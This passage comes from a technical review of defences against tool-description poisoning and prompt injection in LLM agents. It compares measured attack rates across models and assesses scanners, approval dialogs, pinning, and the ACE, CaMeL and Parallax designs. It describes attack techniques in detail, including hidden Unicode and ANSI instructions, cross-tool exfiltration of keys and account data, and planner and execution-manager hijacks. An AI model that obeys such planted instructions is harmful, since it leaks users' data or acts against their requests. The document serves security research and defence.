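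### Measurements on 2026 models

Newer models have since superseded the ones in MCPTox. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026, each through up to 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build a harness. They ran 45 attack scenarios, 26 of which put the hostile text in a tool's description. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the agents execute their tool calls, and they planted a secret file and set up a server to collect whatever the agents sent.

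Attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of the valid runs. In about a third of the successful runs, the agent contacted the collection server, and in 255 runs it delivered the secret. In most of the other successful runs, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that recorded the request but sent nothing further.

The models differed enormously:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
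| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Refusals were no longer rare either. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 made the harmful call in only ten runs, but in four of them it did so after identifying the text as a prompt injection.

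More capable models were not consistently more susceptible. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did much worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the effort each provider puts into safety training matters more than a model's size or age, which is plausible, though they could not observe that effort.

The low rates may understate the risk, because all the scenarios derive from published techniques. A recent model may have seen similar texts in training, and an attacker who writes a new text for a particular model could succeed more often. The rates also depend heavily on the attacks and the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9 per cent of the attacks in MCPTox but only 3.6 per cent here.

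*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) measures how often agents called a malicious tool in attacks through WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to an agent. In five attacks that depended mainly on the wording of the tool description, the rate ranged from 0 to 78 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 0 to 50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The average for the newer models was never higher than for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a developer could hardly rely on a model whose resistance varies that much with the phrasing.

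### What isolating a server interrupts

A local MCP server already runs in a separate process. Developers can also put it in a container, which gives it its own view of the file system and can limit its network access. Containers help prevent a malicious tool from compromising the host machine, and Huang and colleagues recommend them for that purpose. But they also say that the exploitation happens in the model's reasoning, on the client's side of the connection.

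*MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how Claude Desktop launches a local server each time the app starts and inserts the server's tool definitions into the system prompt. The tool descriptions enter the shared context even though the server's code stays in its own process or container.

Server isolation therefore doesn't interrupt the first three of the five steps, which end when the planner proposes a call. What happens in the fourth and fifth steps depends on whose tool the planner chose.

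If the agent chose the malicious server's own tool, isolation can help somewhat. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, Cursor's agent read the private key and passed it to the malicious server as an argument. A container around that server would not have stopped the agent from reading the key. If the server ran locally, a container without network access could have stopped it from sending the key any further, blocking the fifth step. This isn't possible for a remote server or a tool that needs the network.

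Isolating the malicious server does not stop the attack if the planner chooses another server's tool. In the email experiment, the trusted server sent the messages with its ordinary rights, and the addition tool did not run. Even shutting down the malicious server's process would not have helped while its tool description remained in the context.

The 2026 measurements support this for processes. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the malicious server and the legitimate one as separate processes, connected to the harness only through their standard input and output. The attacks still succeeded at the rates given above. Shaikh and Montaruli did not put the servers in containers, but a container would have passed on the same text. They make a similar point about the sandbox in which smolagents, one of the frameworks, can run an agent's code.

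Restricting the trusted servers can do more good because it limits the harm the planner can cause. A file server confined to one project folder cannot return a private key stored elsewhere, whatever the planner has read.

At the second step, the harness could check a description before the model reads it, but Shaikh and Montaruli found no such check in the code of any of the 12 frameworks. Nine of them had nearly the same overall attack success rate, between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6 per cent, because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 scenarios. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6 per cent, because its executor rarely completed the outgoing call, although the model still proposed it.

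Results vary more among finished products. Huang and colleagues tried four attacks on seven MCP clients in November 2025. Cursor failed to stop any of them, while Claude Desktop stopped three and partly stopped the fourth. They infer that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two. Most of the clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas Cursor used its default selection of models. Huang and colleagues also attribute the blocked file thefts to the model refusing.

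### Scanning descriptions

Ten days after its disclosure, Invariant Labs released a scanner. *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presents it as protection against both tool poisoning and rug pulls. A scanner works before or during the second step. If it recognises the hostile text, the model never reads that text and no later defence is needed.

Malicious text is difficult to recognise. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios. It missed the others because the attacker had put the text somewhere other than the description, written it in another language, phrased it as a policy or hidden it in invisible characters. The false notice in the account-backup example also reads like a policy, so such a scanner might well miss it.

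The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 descriptions from legitimate public servers. Six of the nine only mentioned another tool, for instance to recommend using it instead.

A scanner that uses a language model would presumably recognise more phrasings, but that model would have to read the hostile text too.

### Asking the user

Users can approve a server when they install it and approve individual calls. In principle, approving calls works well against the email attack, because someone who reads the recipient's address will see that it is wrong.

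The client may not show the address clearly. Seven months after Invariant Labs criticised Cursor's dialog, Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline listed all the arguments but made the user scroll sideways to read long ones. An attacker can put the stolen data beyond the visible part. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, also note that some users automatically accept several tool calls without looking at the definitions, inputs or outputs. Trail of Bits adds that people often consult an assistant about things they don't know well. A programmer working in an unfamiliar language may not realise that part of a command doesn't belong there.

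Agno, another of the 12 frameworks, can ask the user to confirm a tool call before it runs, but Shaikh and Montaruli point out that the confirmation request doesn't show which text led the model to propose the call. The user who asked for a $5,000 transfer, however careful, would see only a request to email account details for verification, with no sign that it came from the backup tool.

### Text that the user cannot see

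Asking the user to approve the description itself would address this, provided the user and the model read the same text, but they may not. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) showed that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, did not filter terminal control codes out of tool descriptions. These codes normally set things like colour and cursor position, but an attacker could use them to make part of a description invisible on the screen.

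In July 2026, Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, examined a more general way to hide instructions in tool descriptions. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a block of characters once meant for labelling the language of a text. The block contains counterparts of the ordinary Latin letters, but common programs don't display them. A model still receives the underlying bytes, and its software accepts them as valid text. In Rashidi's example, the user sees a tool that "Formats code neatly", while the model receives the same phrase followed by a hidden instruction.

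Rashidi compared this with seven other techniques, using a real MCP client and server. All eight delivered the attacker's text to the point where an agent would add it to the model's context. Four got past a simple keyword filter, but only the invisible characters also got past the simulated approval screen.

In Rashidi's experiment, the approval screen was a stand-in that removes invisible characters, so the result follows almost directly from its design. He tested no shipped client and did not check whether any model would follow the hidden instruction. Shaikh and Montaruli did test an attack scenario with other kinds of invisible characters, and it failed in all 209 valid runs. So the approved text can differ from the delivered text, but it is less clear how much an attacker currently gains from this. A client can easily prevent the mismatch by rejecting such characters or showing a visible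 placeholder for each one, as browsers do for characters missing from their fonts.

### Pinning and signing

The client pins a description by storing a short digest of it when it is approved and comparing later versions with that digest. If a later version doesn't match, the client blocks the tool or asks for approval again. Pinning directly addresses rug pulls, and Invariant Labs, Trail of Bits and Willison all recommended some form of it in 2025. Trail of Bits has also released a proxy that can wrap a server and hold back suspicious responses for review.

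The protocol still doesn't require any of this, and in Rashidi's tests it didn't force a new approval after a description changed. None of the 12 frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli inspected compares successive versions of a tool's description.

Pinning only guarantees that the description hasn't changed since the user approved it. If it was already malicious, the client will keep the malicious version. Honest developers also revise their descriptions, so users will see warnings about harmless changes and may learn to dismiss them.

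A provider can sign a tool description cryptographically, which lets the client verify who issued it and that nobody altered it on the way. This helps against someone who impersonates a known company or tampers with its package, but not against a dishonest provider or an attacker who has broken into the provider's systems and can sign descriptions there. Rashidi notes that a properly signed description can still contain invisible text.

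Both measures also need someone to take responsibility for them, which has proved difficult. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied that protection against rug pulls comes from the host's review of tool calls. LangChain replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet third-party servers.

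## 2025: planning before untrusted text is read

Even if nobody reliably vets tool descriptions, a harness can keep them away from the model that decides what to do. In several designs from 2025, a model writes its plan having seen only trusted text, so untrusted text that comes in later can't add steps to the plan. Whether this protects against tool poisoning depends largely on whether the trusted text includes the tool descriptions.

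ACE, a system built by Li and colleagues, plans before it reads untrusted text. They designed it after finding three ways to attack IsolateGPT, the 2024 system that runs each app in its own process with its own model. They first posted the work in April 2025 and presented it at NDSS in February 2026.

### Three attacks on IsolateGPT

Li and colleagues ran the attacks on IsolateGPT's public code. In each attack, a user wants to know the fare between two streets and has installed the two ride-hailing apps from IsolateGPT's case study, the benign Metro Hail and the malicious Quick Ride.

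An attack called planner manipulation needs only a malicious app description. IsolateGPT keeps only the list of apps from its planner's draft, and no other app can run. Quick Ride's description presented it as a fare calculator but also included an instruction to leave out Metro Hail. The planner followed it, and the user received only Quick Ride's fare, with no sign that a competitor was missing. IsolateGPT's permission dialogs would probably have been little help, because they cover actions an app tries to take, and here the harm was that an app never ran.

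Li and colleagues demonstrate this with one worked example and give no success rate. The attack can evidently work, but it is unclear how often it would succeed or how much that depends on the wording and the model.

The slides from Li and colleagues' conference talk show a more destructive version. The user asks the agent to email a file, but the description of a mathematics tool causes the planner to delete the user's files with the disk tool. This is cross-tool poisoning, as in the account-backup example.

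The other two attacks, execution flow disruption and execution manager hijack, work through app outputs. According to Li and colleagues, IsolateGPT's hub contains a second language model, the execution manager, which chooses the next app to run and reads what the previous one returned. In the disruption attack, Quick Ride returned a false warning that criminals were using all fare calculators. The execution manager stopped before running Metro Hail and reported a technical error. In the hijack, Quick Ride returned instructions to report a normal fare for Quick Ride and an inflated one for Metro Hail. IsolateGPT then gave the user a Metro Hail fare of $85 instead of the $54 that Metro Hail had quoted.

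The hijack had the opposite result to IsolateGPT's case study, in which the same kind of instruction had no effect on Metro Hail's fare. The processes stayed separate both times, but in the hijack the text reached a model that handled both apps. Separate processes don't help much when a shared planner reads every description or a shared manager reads every output.

### The abstract plan

ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three phases. In the abstract phase, a model receives the user's request and nothing from the installed apps, not even their names. It invents tools for handling the request, which Li and colleagues call abstract apps. Each abstract app has a name, a short description and a type signature, which specifies the kinds of data it accepts and returns. A second model call then writes a program that uses these apps.

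For the $5,000 transfer in the account-backup example, the program might look like this:

```
def main():
    status: str = MoneyTransfer(source="A", target="B", amount=5000)
    display(status)
    return status
```

The planner never receives the account-backup tool's description, so the description cannot cause it to add an email. Later steps cannot add one because the program is already fixed.

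The programs use a restricted form of Python. They can contain conditions and loops, but they can't open files, run code they generate or import anything except a mathematics library. Every variable has a declared type, and its value can't be modified in place. These restrictions prevent some accidents, but their main purpose is to make the programs simple enough for other software to analyse before they run.

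A planner that knows nothing about the available tools may invent ones that don't exist. Li and colleagues rely on most tools falling into familiar groups, such as reading files or sending messages. They also let a trusted person supply a general summary of what the agent can do in its environment, as long as the summary contains no text from the apps.

### Matching the plan to installed apps

In the concrete phase, ACE looks for an installed app to match each abstract one. It first compares their descriptions numerically and discards installed apps whose descriptions differ too much. A language model then examines each remaining pair of one abstract and one installed app, and decides whether the installed app can do the job. If it can, the model also writes a short piece of code to convert inputs and outputs between the two apps' formats.

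The model judges every pair separately, so Quick Ride's description is never in the same context as Metro Hail's, and an instruction in it to ignore Metro Hail can't affect the decision about Metro Hail.

Several installed apps may fit the same step, so more than one plan may be possible. In an earlier version of the paper by Li and colleagues, ACE prefers a plan only if the privileges it needs, such as access to files or the network, are a strict subset of the other plan's. ACE breaks ties at random.

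### Checking where information can go

Before anything runs, ACE checks the plan for leaks. Each app has a clearance, and each piece of data has a label, such as medical, financial or personal. The user labels the request. When the plan sends data to an app, the rule, in the simple case where labels are sets of categories, is:

```
labels(input 1) ∪ ... ∪ labels(input n)  ⊆  clearance(app)
```

An app may receive data only if it is cleared for every category attached to any of the inputs. ACE then labels the app's output with every category the app is cleared for, since the output might include anything the app can access. Li and colleagues give the example of a plan that loads bank details and passes them to an email app. ACE blocks the plan because the details are labelled "financial" and the email app is cleared only for "personal".

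The analysis also finds less obvious leaks. A loop might send a variable over the network and then load bank details into that variable, so the details leak on the second pass. ACE therefore analyses the loop repeatedly until the labels stop changing. A program can also reveal a secret without copying it, for instance by writing 0 if the secret starts with 0 and 1 otherwise. To catch this, ACE applies the condition's label to everything inside the branch.

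If no choice of apps satisfies the rules, ACE stops with an error. A policy that keeps financial data away from the email app would stop the theft in the account-backup example but, like other exact rules, would also block some legitimate emails.

The check also depends on correct labels. Li and colleagues warn that users must label every information source and that the analysis will miss a leak from any source they label wrongly. They do not claim a formal proof, because Python's behaviour is too complex for one, but they suggest that a purpose-built language might make a proof possible.

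### Isolated execution

In the last phase, ACE does use separate processes. A privileged orchestrator starts a plan worker, which runs the program in a container without access to the user's files. The orchestrator also starts a container for each app, with only the privileges that app needs. The containers exchange messages only with the orchestrator, which checks that the data has the declared types. ACE treats an app's output as data and never has a language model read it to choose the next step.

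Li and colleagues worry less about malice in the plan worker than about accidents, such as a badly written program overwriting system files. They acknowledge that the orchestrator can't track how far the program has got. An attacker who took control of the plan worker could therefore request app calls that were not in the plan without the orchestrator detecting it. OpenSSH's monitor is stricter because it tracks the stage of each login.

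ACE uses both process and context separation. Its containers limit what an app's code can do to the machine and to other apps. Context separation protects against poisoned descriptions by limiting what the abstract planner reads, and it would work just as well if both planners ran in one process.

### ACE's results

All three attacks on IsolateGPT failed against ACE, whichever models it used. In the hijack attack, ACE expected a number from Quick Ride but received a paragraph of text. It showed the user Metro Hail's correct fare and a type error for Quick Ride.

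The planner manipulation test was easier than it looks because the user's request in the published example names both services, so the abstract planner included a separate fare calculator for each. If a user asked only for "the fare", the plan might include just one fare calculator, which either app could fill. ACE's planning language has a function for calling every app that fits a step, but the planner has to include it in the plan.

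On InjecAgent, the benchmark that supplied most of IsolateGPT's test cases, ACE did not run the attacker's app in any of 1,054 cases. A Mistral model fine-tuned to separate instructions from data let through 7 per cent of the attacks. On Agent Security Bench, ACE ran the attacker's app in 3 of 2,000 trials. Both benchmarks put the hostile text in the outputs of apps, so neither ACE result shows whether it resists poisoned descriptions.

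ACE is less impressive at completing tasks. For InjecAgent, the table shows how often ACE successfully ran the app the user needed. The other columns show correct final results on LangChain's tool-use benchmark:

| Models | InjecAgent | Typing with one tool | Typing with 26 tools | Database questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 100% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | not given | 95.0% | 80.0% | 85.7% |
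| GPT-4o, with o3-mini for matching | 85.3% | 100% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.7% | not given | not given | not given |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 60.2% | not given | not given | not given |

IsolateGPT had completed every typing task with an older model. ACE completed 80 per cent of the tasks in the version with 26 tools, which suggests that planning without seeing the tools lowers the success rate, even on a toy task.

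Li and colleagues describe a failure that shows the drawback of planning before reading tool descriptions. A user asked the agent to find "my future flight". The abstract planner generated a hypothetical tool that searches for future flights by origin, destination and date. The installed app searched for existing reservations, which was what the user needed, but the matching model classified the two tools as different and ACE stopped. An ordinary planner would have read the reservation tool's description and probably interpreted the request correctly. Users can avoid such failures by adding detail to their requests, but they would have to know that it was needed.

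Matching also gets more expensive as the number of pairs grows, because it requires more model calls. With GPT-4o, a typing task cost about $0.01 with one tool and $0.55 with 26. ACE took about 11 seconds per query with one tool and 20 seconds with 26 tools. Li and colleagues say these times compare favourably with IsolateGPT's published times, although the two systems used different models. So far, ACE handles only single requests, not conversations.

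### Poisoned descriptions at the matching step

In ACE, the matching model still reads tool descriptions, one at a time, so an attacker can write a description that targets that model instead of the planner.

The matching model's instructions make it fairly easy for an attacker's tool to be chosen. Under the prompt that Li and colleagues published with the earlier version, the model must match the two tools if at all possible and reject the pair only when their descriptions have completely different purposes. An attacker who wants to be chosen for money transfers may only need to describe a plausible money transfer tool. Something like this happened by accident in the three Agent Security Bench trials, where ACE selected the attacker's app without any hostile instruction because it suited the user's task. Li and colleagues don't count these trials as security violations, which is reasonable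 for a test of prompt injection, but a user whose financial data had gone to an attacker's app might consider it a violation.

The rule for choosing between suitable apps may even help the attacker. Developers declare what privileges their apps require, so a dishonest developer could declare very few to get their app chosen. Since ACE enforces the declared privileges, the app would have little access to the user's machine, but it would still receive whatever data the plan sends to that step.

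A hostile description might also affect how the conversion code fills in the arguments, because the matching model writes that code after reading the description. However, the code handles only calls to the attacker's own app, which could misuse its inputs anyway. Li and colleagues did not test attacks of this kind, so all of this is inference from the design.

ACE stops the attacker from misusing other people's tools, such as the email tool in the account-backup example. In that example, the poisoned description could at most make the agent call the backup tool instead of the transfer tool. If the backup tool's code is not malicious, the transfer fails but no account details leak. To steal anything, the attacker would also have to control the tool's code, and would then get only the data that the user's request required for that step.

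### CaMeL and the program written in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also has a model write a program before it encounters untrusted data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this pattern code-then-execute and treat it as the Dual LLM pattern taken to its limit. Debenedetti is a co-author of both papers. Suppose the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to a manager, John Doe. The privileged model writes something like this:

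```
events = read_calendar(today)
text = quarantined_model("format as a list", events)
send_email(text, to="john.doe@company.com")
```

When the program runs, a hostile instruction in a calendar entry can influence the quarantined model and change what the email contains. It can't change the recipient, add a second email or delete the calendar, because the privileged model wrote the program before the calendar was read.

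Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant replying to an attacker's email. A hidden instruction in the email could make the assistant search for sensitive information and encode it in the reply with characters the user can't see. A fixed sequence of actions doesn't prevent this, because searching and replying were both in the plan and the email changes only what the assistant searches for and writes. CaMeL therefore adds capabilities and security policies to the Dual LLM pattern. Li and colleagues describe the capabilities as fine-grained restrictions on data and control flow, which a custom Python interpreter enforces while the program runs. ACE checks most of its rules before execution, whereas an interpreter can check actual values as they arise.

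The pattern needs two model calls that read different text and an interpreter that enforces the rules on the program, but these don't have to run in separate operating-system processes.

Exposure to tool poisoning depends on how the privileged model learns which functions it can call. To write the third line of the program, it needs to know that an email function exists and what arguments it takes. ACE avoids the problem by having the planner invent its own functions. In code-then-execute, the model writes calls to the agent's real tools, so it presumably needs their signatures and at least some documentation. Documentation from the agent's developer is as trustworthy as the rest of the agent's code, but if it comes from a stranger's MCP server, any hostile text in it is already in the context when the model writes the plan.

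As with the Dual LLM pattern, the quarantined model would then offer no protection in the account-backup example. The program itself could include the line that emails the account details, and only a policy on where those details may go would stop it. This too is inferred from the pattern, not measured on CaMeL. Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of f-Secure, a 2024 design that also plans from trusted input and restricts information flows. It trusts app descriptions and schemas without checking them, so a compromised description can undermine its rules.

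### Passing on numbers and choices instead of text

Both ACE and CaMeL prevent any information in untrusted data from reaching the planner. This is a problem when the plan depends on that data. For example, an agent that fixes software bugs has to base its plan on the bug report, which anyone on the internet may have written.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, propose letting a small amount of information through. As in the Dual LLM pattern, a quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and a privileged agent chooses the actions. The quarantined agent may return four types of data:

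- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
- true or false
- a choice from a fixed list that the developer wrote in advance

Willison had already allowed the fixed list. Jacob and colleagues add the other types and let the quarantined agent combine several values in one structured message, which they call a handoff. They keep any lists short because an attacker could encode a sentence as a long series of numbers. Free text reaches the privileged agent only inside variables that it can't read.

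The researchers tried this approach on three agents, including a shopping agent and a calendar agent. The shopping agent has to judge products partly by customer reviews, so the quarantined agent scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and again on how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews. The calendar agent arranges meetings by email and receives only a list of suggested time slots from the other person's messages.

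In the more elaborate bug-fixing agent, the quarantined agent investigates the bug report and returns a bug type from a list of common ones, an estimate of the fix's size, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planning agent uses this to write three repair plans. A quarantined judge, which can read the bug report, picks the best plan and returns only its number. The privileged agent then carries out that plan on a clean copy of the code.

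| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The tests used one fixed attack text for each agent, so the zeros alone are not strong evidence that the defence would stop a persistent attacker. A better argument for the defence is that a number between 0 and 10 can't contain an instruction, however clever the attacker is.

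The quarantined agent's output can still be false. A malicious review might cause the quarantined agent to give a good product a score of zero, and a malicious bug report might lead the privileged agent to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues regard this as deception, distinct from prompt injection, and don't claim to prevent it. Taking the median score from many reviews limits the effect of any one reviewer, but a bug report usually has only one author.

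The shopping and calendar agents succeeded as often as before, presumably because scores and time slots contain nearly everything those tasks need from the untrusted text. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, which the researchers attribute to the importance of ordinary language in describing a bug. Designing that handoff also took considerable trial and error, and someone would have to repeat the work for each new kind of task.

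The method requires separate contexts but generally not separate processes. The bug-fixing agent is a partial exception. Unlike Willison's, its quarantined agent can run commands, and it may have followed hostile instructions while doing so. The privileged agent therefore needs a copy of the code that the quarantined agent could not have altered.

### Restricted types for tool descriptions

Jacob and colleagues address hostile data and don't discuss tool descriptions, so applying their method to tool poisoning is an inference, though it seems possible in principle. A quarantined model could read each description and assign the tool a category, such as email sender, file reader or payment service, from a list written by the harness's developer. Instructions hidden in the provider's description would not reach the planner, because it would see only the category and a standard explanation of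 it.

ACE's matching step is already close to this. For each pair of apps, the matching model returns a yes or no, which is a permitted type, but it also returns conversion code, which is not.

Tool descriptions often contain information that doesn't fit a fixed list. The transfer tool in the account-backup example legitimately requires the user's identity to be verified first, but a planner that saw only "payment service" would not know this. The developer could add a field for tools that must run beforehand, filled in from the list of installed tools. But then the attacker's description could cause the quarantined model to name the email tool in that field. The planner would receive a well-formed value with no free text, and could still be led to send an email before each transfer. The theft would be harder because the field couldn't contain the attacker's address, but restricting the field's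 type only limits how an attacker can express a false claim and doesn't prevent one.

A provider could also misrepresent what its tool does, and an unusual tool might not fit any category. Restricted types might work quite well for a small set of common tools, but the bug-fixing result suggests that the loss could be substantial for an agent meant to use any published tool.

### What the restrictions cost

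In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues surveyed designs of this kind and concluded that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents that can do less. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any harmful action.

They describe the cost of each pattern in words, without measurements:

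| Pattern | Restriction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Developers must anticipate each type of request, and the agent loses much of a language model's flexibility |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Tasks in which the next step depends on an earlier result are difficult |
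| Map-reduce and Dual LLM | Models without tools read the untrusted text and return restricted answers or variables | Some tasks can't be divided this way, and the main model may struggle to write a correct plan |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program in advance | The program must allow for variation, such as an unknown number of recipients |

A sixth pattern removes the user's prompt from the context before the model writes its answer. It mainly defends against hostile prompts and has little relevance to tool descriptions.

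How much usefulness an agent loses by planning first depends heavily on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because other people's messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because if the model can't read the results of a query, it can't check whether they answer the question and try another query if they don't.

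Some of the patterns also protect less than they seem to. An assistant that organises files might commit in advance to using only the commands for finding and moving them. A hostile file could still get the assistant to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. In the safer version, a separate model reads each file and returns only a category, so a hostile file can affect only its own destination.

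"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" includes case studies of file, database and email assistants in which the attacker controls the data or the user's prompt, and the tools belong to the agent's developer. The paper describes the action-selector pattern as "trivially immune" to prompt injection in the file assistant because the model never reads any data. If the tools came from strangers, the model would still read the tool descriptions to select an action.

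All of the patterns are forms of context separation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class sandboxing as a general precaution that every agent should take where possible, alongside any of the patterns. They particularly recommend it for the database agent, which writes and runs its own Python code. A sandbox can keep that code from damaging the production system or contacting an outside server, but the agent could still reveal confidential records in its answers and charts.

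## 2026: the model in a process that cannot run tools

The designs of 2025 mostly control what the planner reads. Parallax, which Fokou published in April 2026, instead assumes that the planner will at some point follow hostile text, and stops the planner from acting on its own. The language model runs in one operating-system process and the tools run in another, with a validator between them. This follows OpenSSH's separation of monitor and child more literally than most agent designs do.

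Fokou presents Parallax as a set of principles. OpenParallax is his open-source implementation, a personal agent written in Go that runs on the user's machine.

### Three processes

A process manager starts the engine and restarts it after a crash. The engine in turn starts the agent process.

The agent process holds the conversation, sends it to the model provider and receives the model's replies. It contains no code for running tools, so it can only forward the model's tool requests to the engine. Fokou treats this process as fully untrusted, however well the provider has trained the model.

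The engine contains the code that runs tools, the connections to MCP servers, the audit log and the validator, which Fokou calls Shield. It has full access to the machine but keeps no conversation history and does no planning. It uses a language model only to judge certain proposed actions.

The two processes communicate through gRPC, a widely used system that lets one program call a fixed set of functions in another. A tool call takes this route:

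```
model → agent process → gRPC → Shield → tool
tool's result → gRPC → agent process → model
```

The interface has no function for reading or changing Shield. When the agent process starts, it receives a random token, which it must present in its first message. This prevents another program on the machine from posing as the agent.

Unlike OpenSSH's monitor, the engine has to accept requests for many tools in almost any order. The process boundary guarantees that every request reaches Shield, but a harmful one still gets through if Shield wrongly approves it.

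### Checks on the sandbox

A separate process can still open the user's files, so the agent process also needs a sandbox. It tests the sandbox at each start by trying to write a file, read a known file, connect to a forbidden address and inspect the engine through the directory where Linux exposes running processes. All four attempts should fail, and according to Fokou's paper, OpenParallax refuses to start if any succeeds.

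The project's documentation promises less. According to OpenParallax's *Structural Isolation*, the sandbox is "best-effort", and on a system that doesn't support it the agent starts anyway and logs the gap. The restrictions also vary by system:

| System | Files | Network | Starting other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.13 or later | Workspace, read only | Model provider and engine only, from version 6.7 | Blocked |
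| macOS | Workspace, read only | Blocked | Blocked |
| Windows | No restriction | No restriction | Blocked |

On Windows, an attacker who got their own code running in the agent process could read the user's files and send them out without going through the engine. A poisoned tool description doesn't normally let an attacker run code there. It changes what the model requests, and the agent process still forwards the request to Shield. The gap therefore matters more for programming errors in the agent than for tool poisoning.

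### Four tiers of validation

Shield first applies fixed rules, compiled into the program, that protect its own configuration and logs. It then uses up to four tiers:

- **Tier 0** is a list of rules that deny an action, allow it or send it to a particular later tier, depending on its type and any file path. One rule denies all access to the folder that holds the user's private login keys. Actions that match no rule go to Tier 1.
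- **Tier 1** combines 37 pattern rules with a classifier, a small language model that Fokou trained on about 16,000 examples to recognise prompt injection. Either can block an action. If the classifier suspects an injection but its confidence is below 85 per cent, the action goes to Tier 2.
- **Tier 2** is a separate large language model, the evaluator, which allows the action, blocks it or refers it to the user. By default, Shield can call it 100 times a day.
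- **Tier 3** is the user. If nobody answers within five minutes, Shield refuses the action.

If a tier fails with an error, Shield blocks the action.

The evaluator receives only the action's type and contents. Fokou withholds the conversation and the user's request so that text which misled the planner can't mislead the evaluator too. The action's contents, such as the body of an email, could still include an instruction aimed at the evaluator. Shield therefore gives the evaluator a secret string to repeat and blocks the action if the string is missing from the answer. This catches an injection that disrupts the whole answer, but presumably not one that changes the verdict and leaves the string intact.

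Seven types of action skip the classifier by default, because it wrongly flagged too many ordinary actions of these types as attacks. They include sending email, making web requests, and writing and deleting files. These actions go from the pattern rules to the evaluator.

The released program also lets some commands bypass all four tiers. OpenParallax's *Changelog* lists common developer commands, including `git`, `npm` and `make`, that run without evaluation to save time. But `make` runs whatever commands a project's build file contains, and Fokou acknowledges that Shield checks the command that starts a script but not the script itself. A compromised planner might therefore write a harmful build file and then run it unchecked. Shield could stop this only when the planner writes the file.

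### Data labels and snapshots

Some attacks consist of steps that look harmless one at a time, such as reading a file and then sending a message. Parallax therefore labels data as public, internal, confidential or restricted when a tool reads it, based mainly on the file path and recognisable patterns in the content. Shield takes the label into account when the planner later proposes to send the data somewhere.

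Data is hard to track through a language model because the model can reword anything it reads. In the first release of OpenParallax, the agent could read a `.env` file, which usually holds passwords, and then send an email. Version 0.1.1 closed this gap by having the engine record the most sensitive label it has encountered in a session and apply it to later emails and web requests. According to OpenParallax's *Action Validation*, an agent that has read a `.env` file cannot send any email for the rest of the session. This rule is crude because it also blocks harmless emails, but it works however the model rewords the password.

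OpenParallax also saves a copy of a file before a tool overwrites or deletes it, so the user can restore it. This doesn't help with an email that has already been sent. For irreversible external actions, Fokou recommends a policy that requires human approval, although by default requests to send email go to the evaluator instead.

### Tool groups and MCP servers

At first the planner can call only `load_tools` and sees short descriptions of the available tool groups. It loads a group when it needs one. Fokou argues that a compromised planner can misuse only the tools it has loaded, and a request for a summary may need none.

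This protects less than it seems to, because the planner decides what to load. Loading happens in the agent process without involving Shield, so a planner already following hostile text could presumably load the email tool. Fokou did not test the mechanism. The more useful effect against tool poisoning may be that descriptions in groups the planner never loads stay out of its context.

The engine acts as the MCP client for external tools. According to OpenParallax's *MCP Integration*, it starts a server when needed, requests its list of tools and makes their names and descriptions available to the model. It adds the server's name to each tool's name, which prevents a malicious tool from taking the name of a legitimate one. Shield then evaluates every call, but the documentation describes no check on the tool descriptions.

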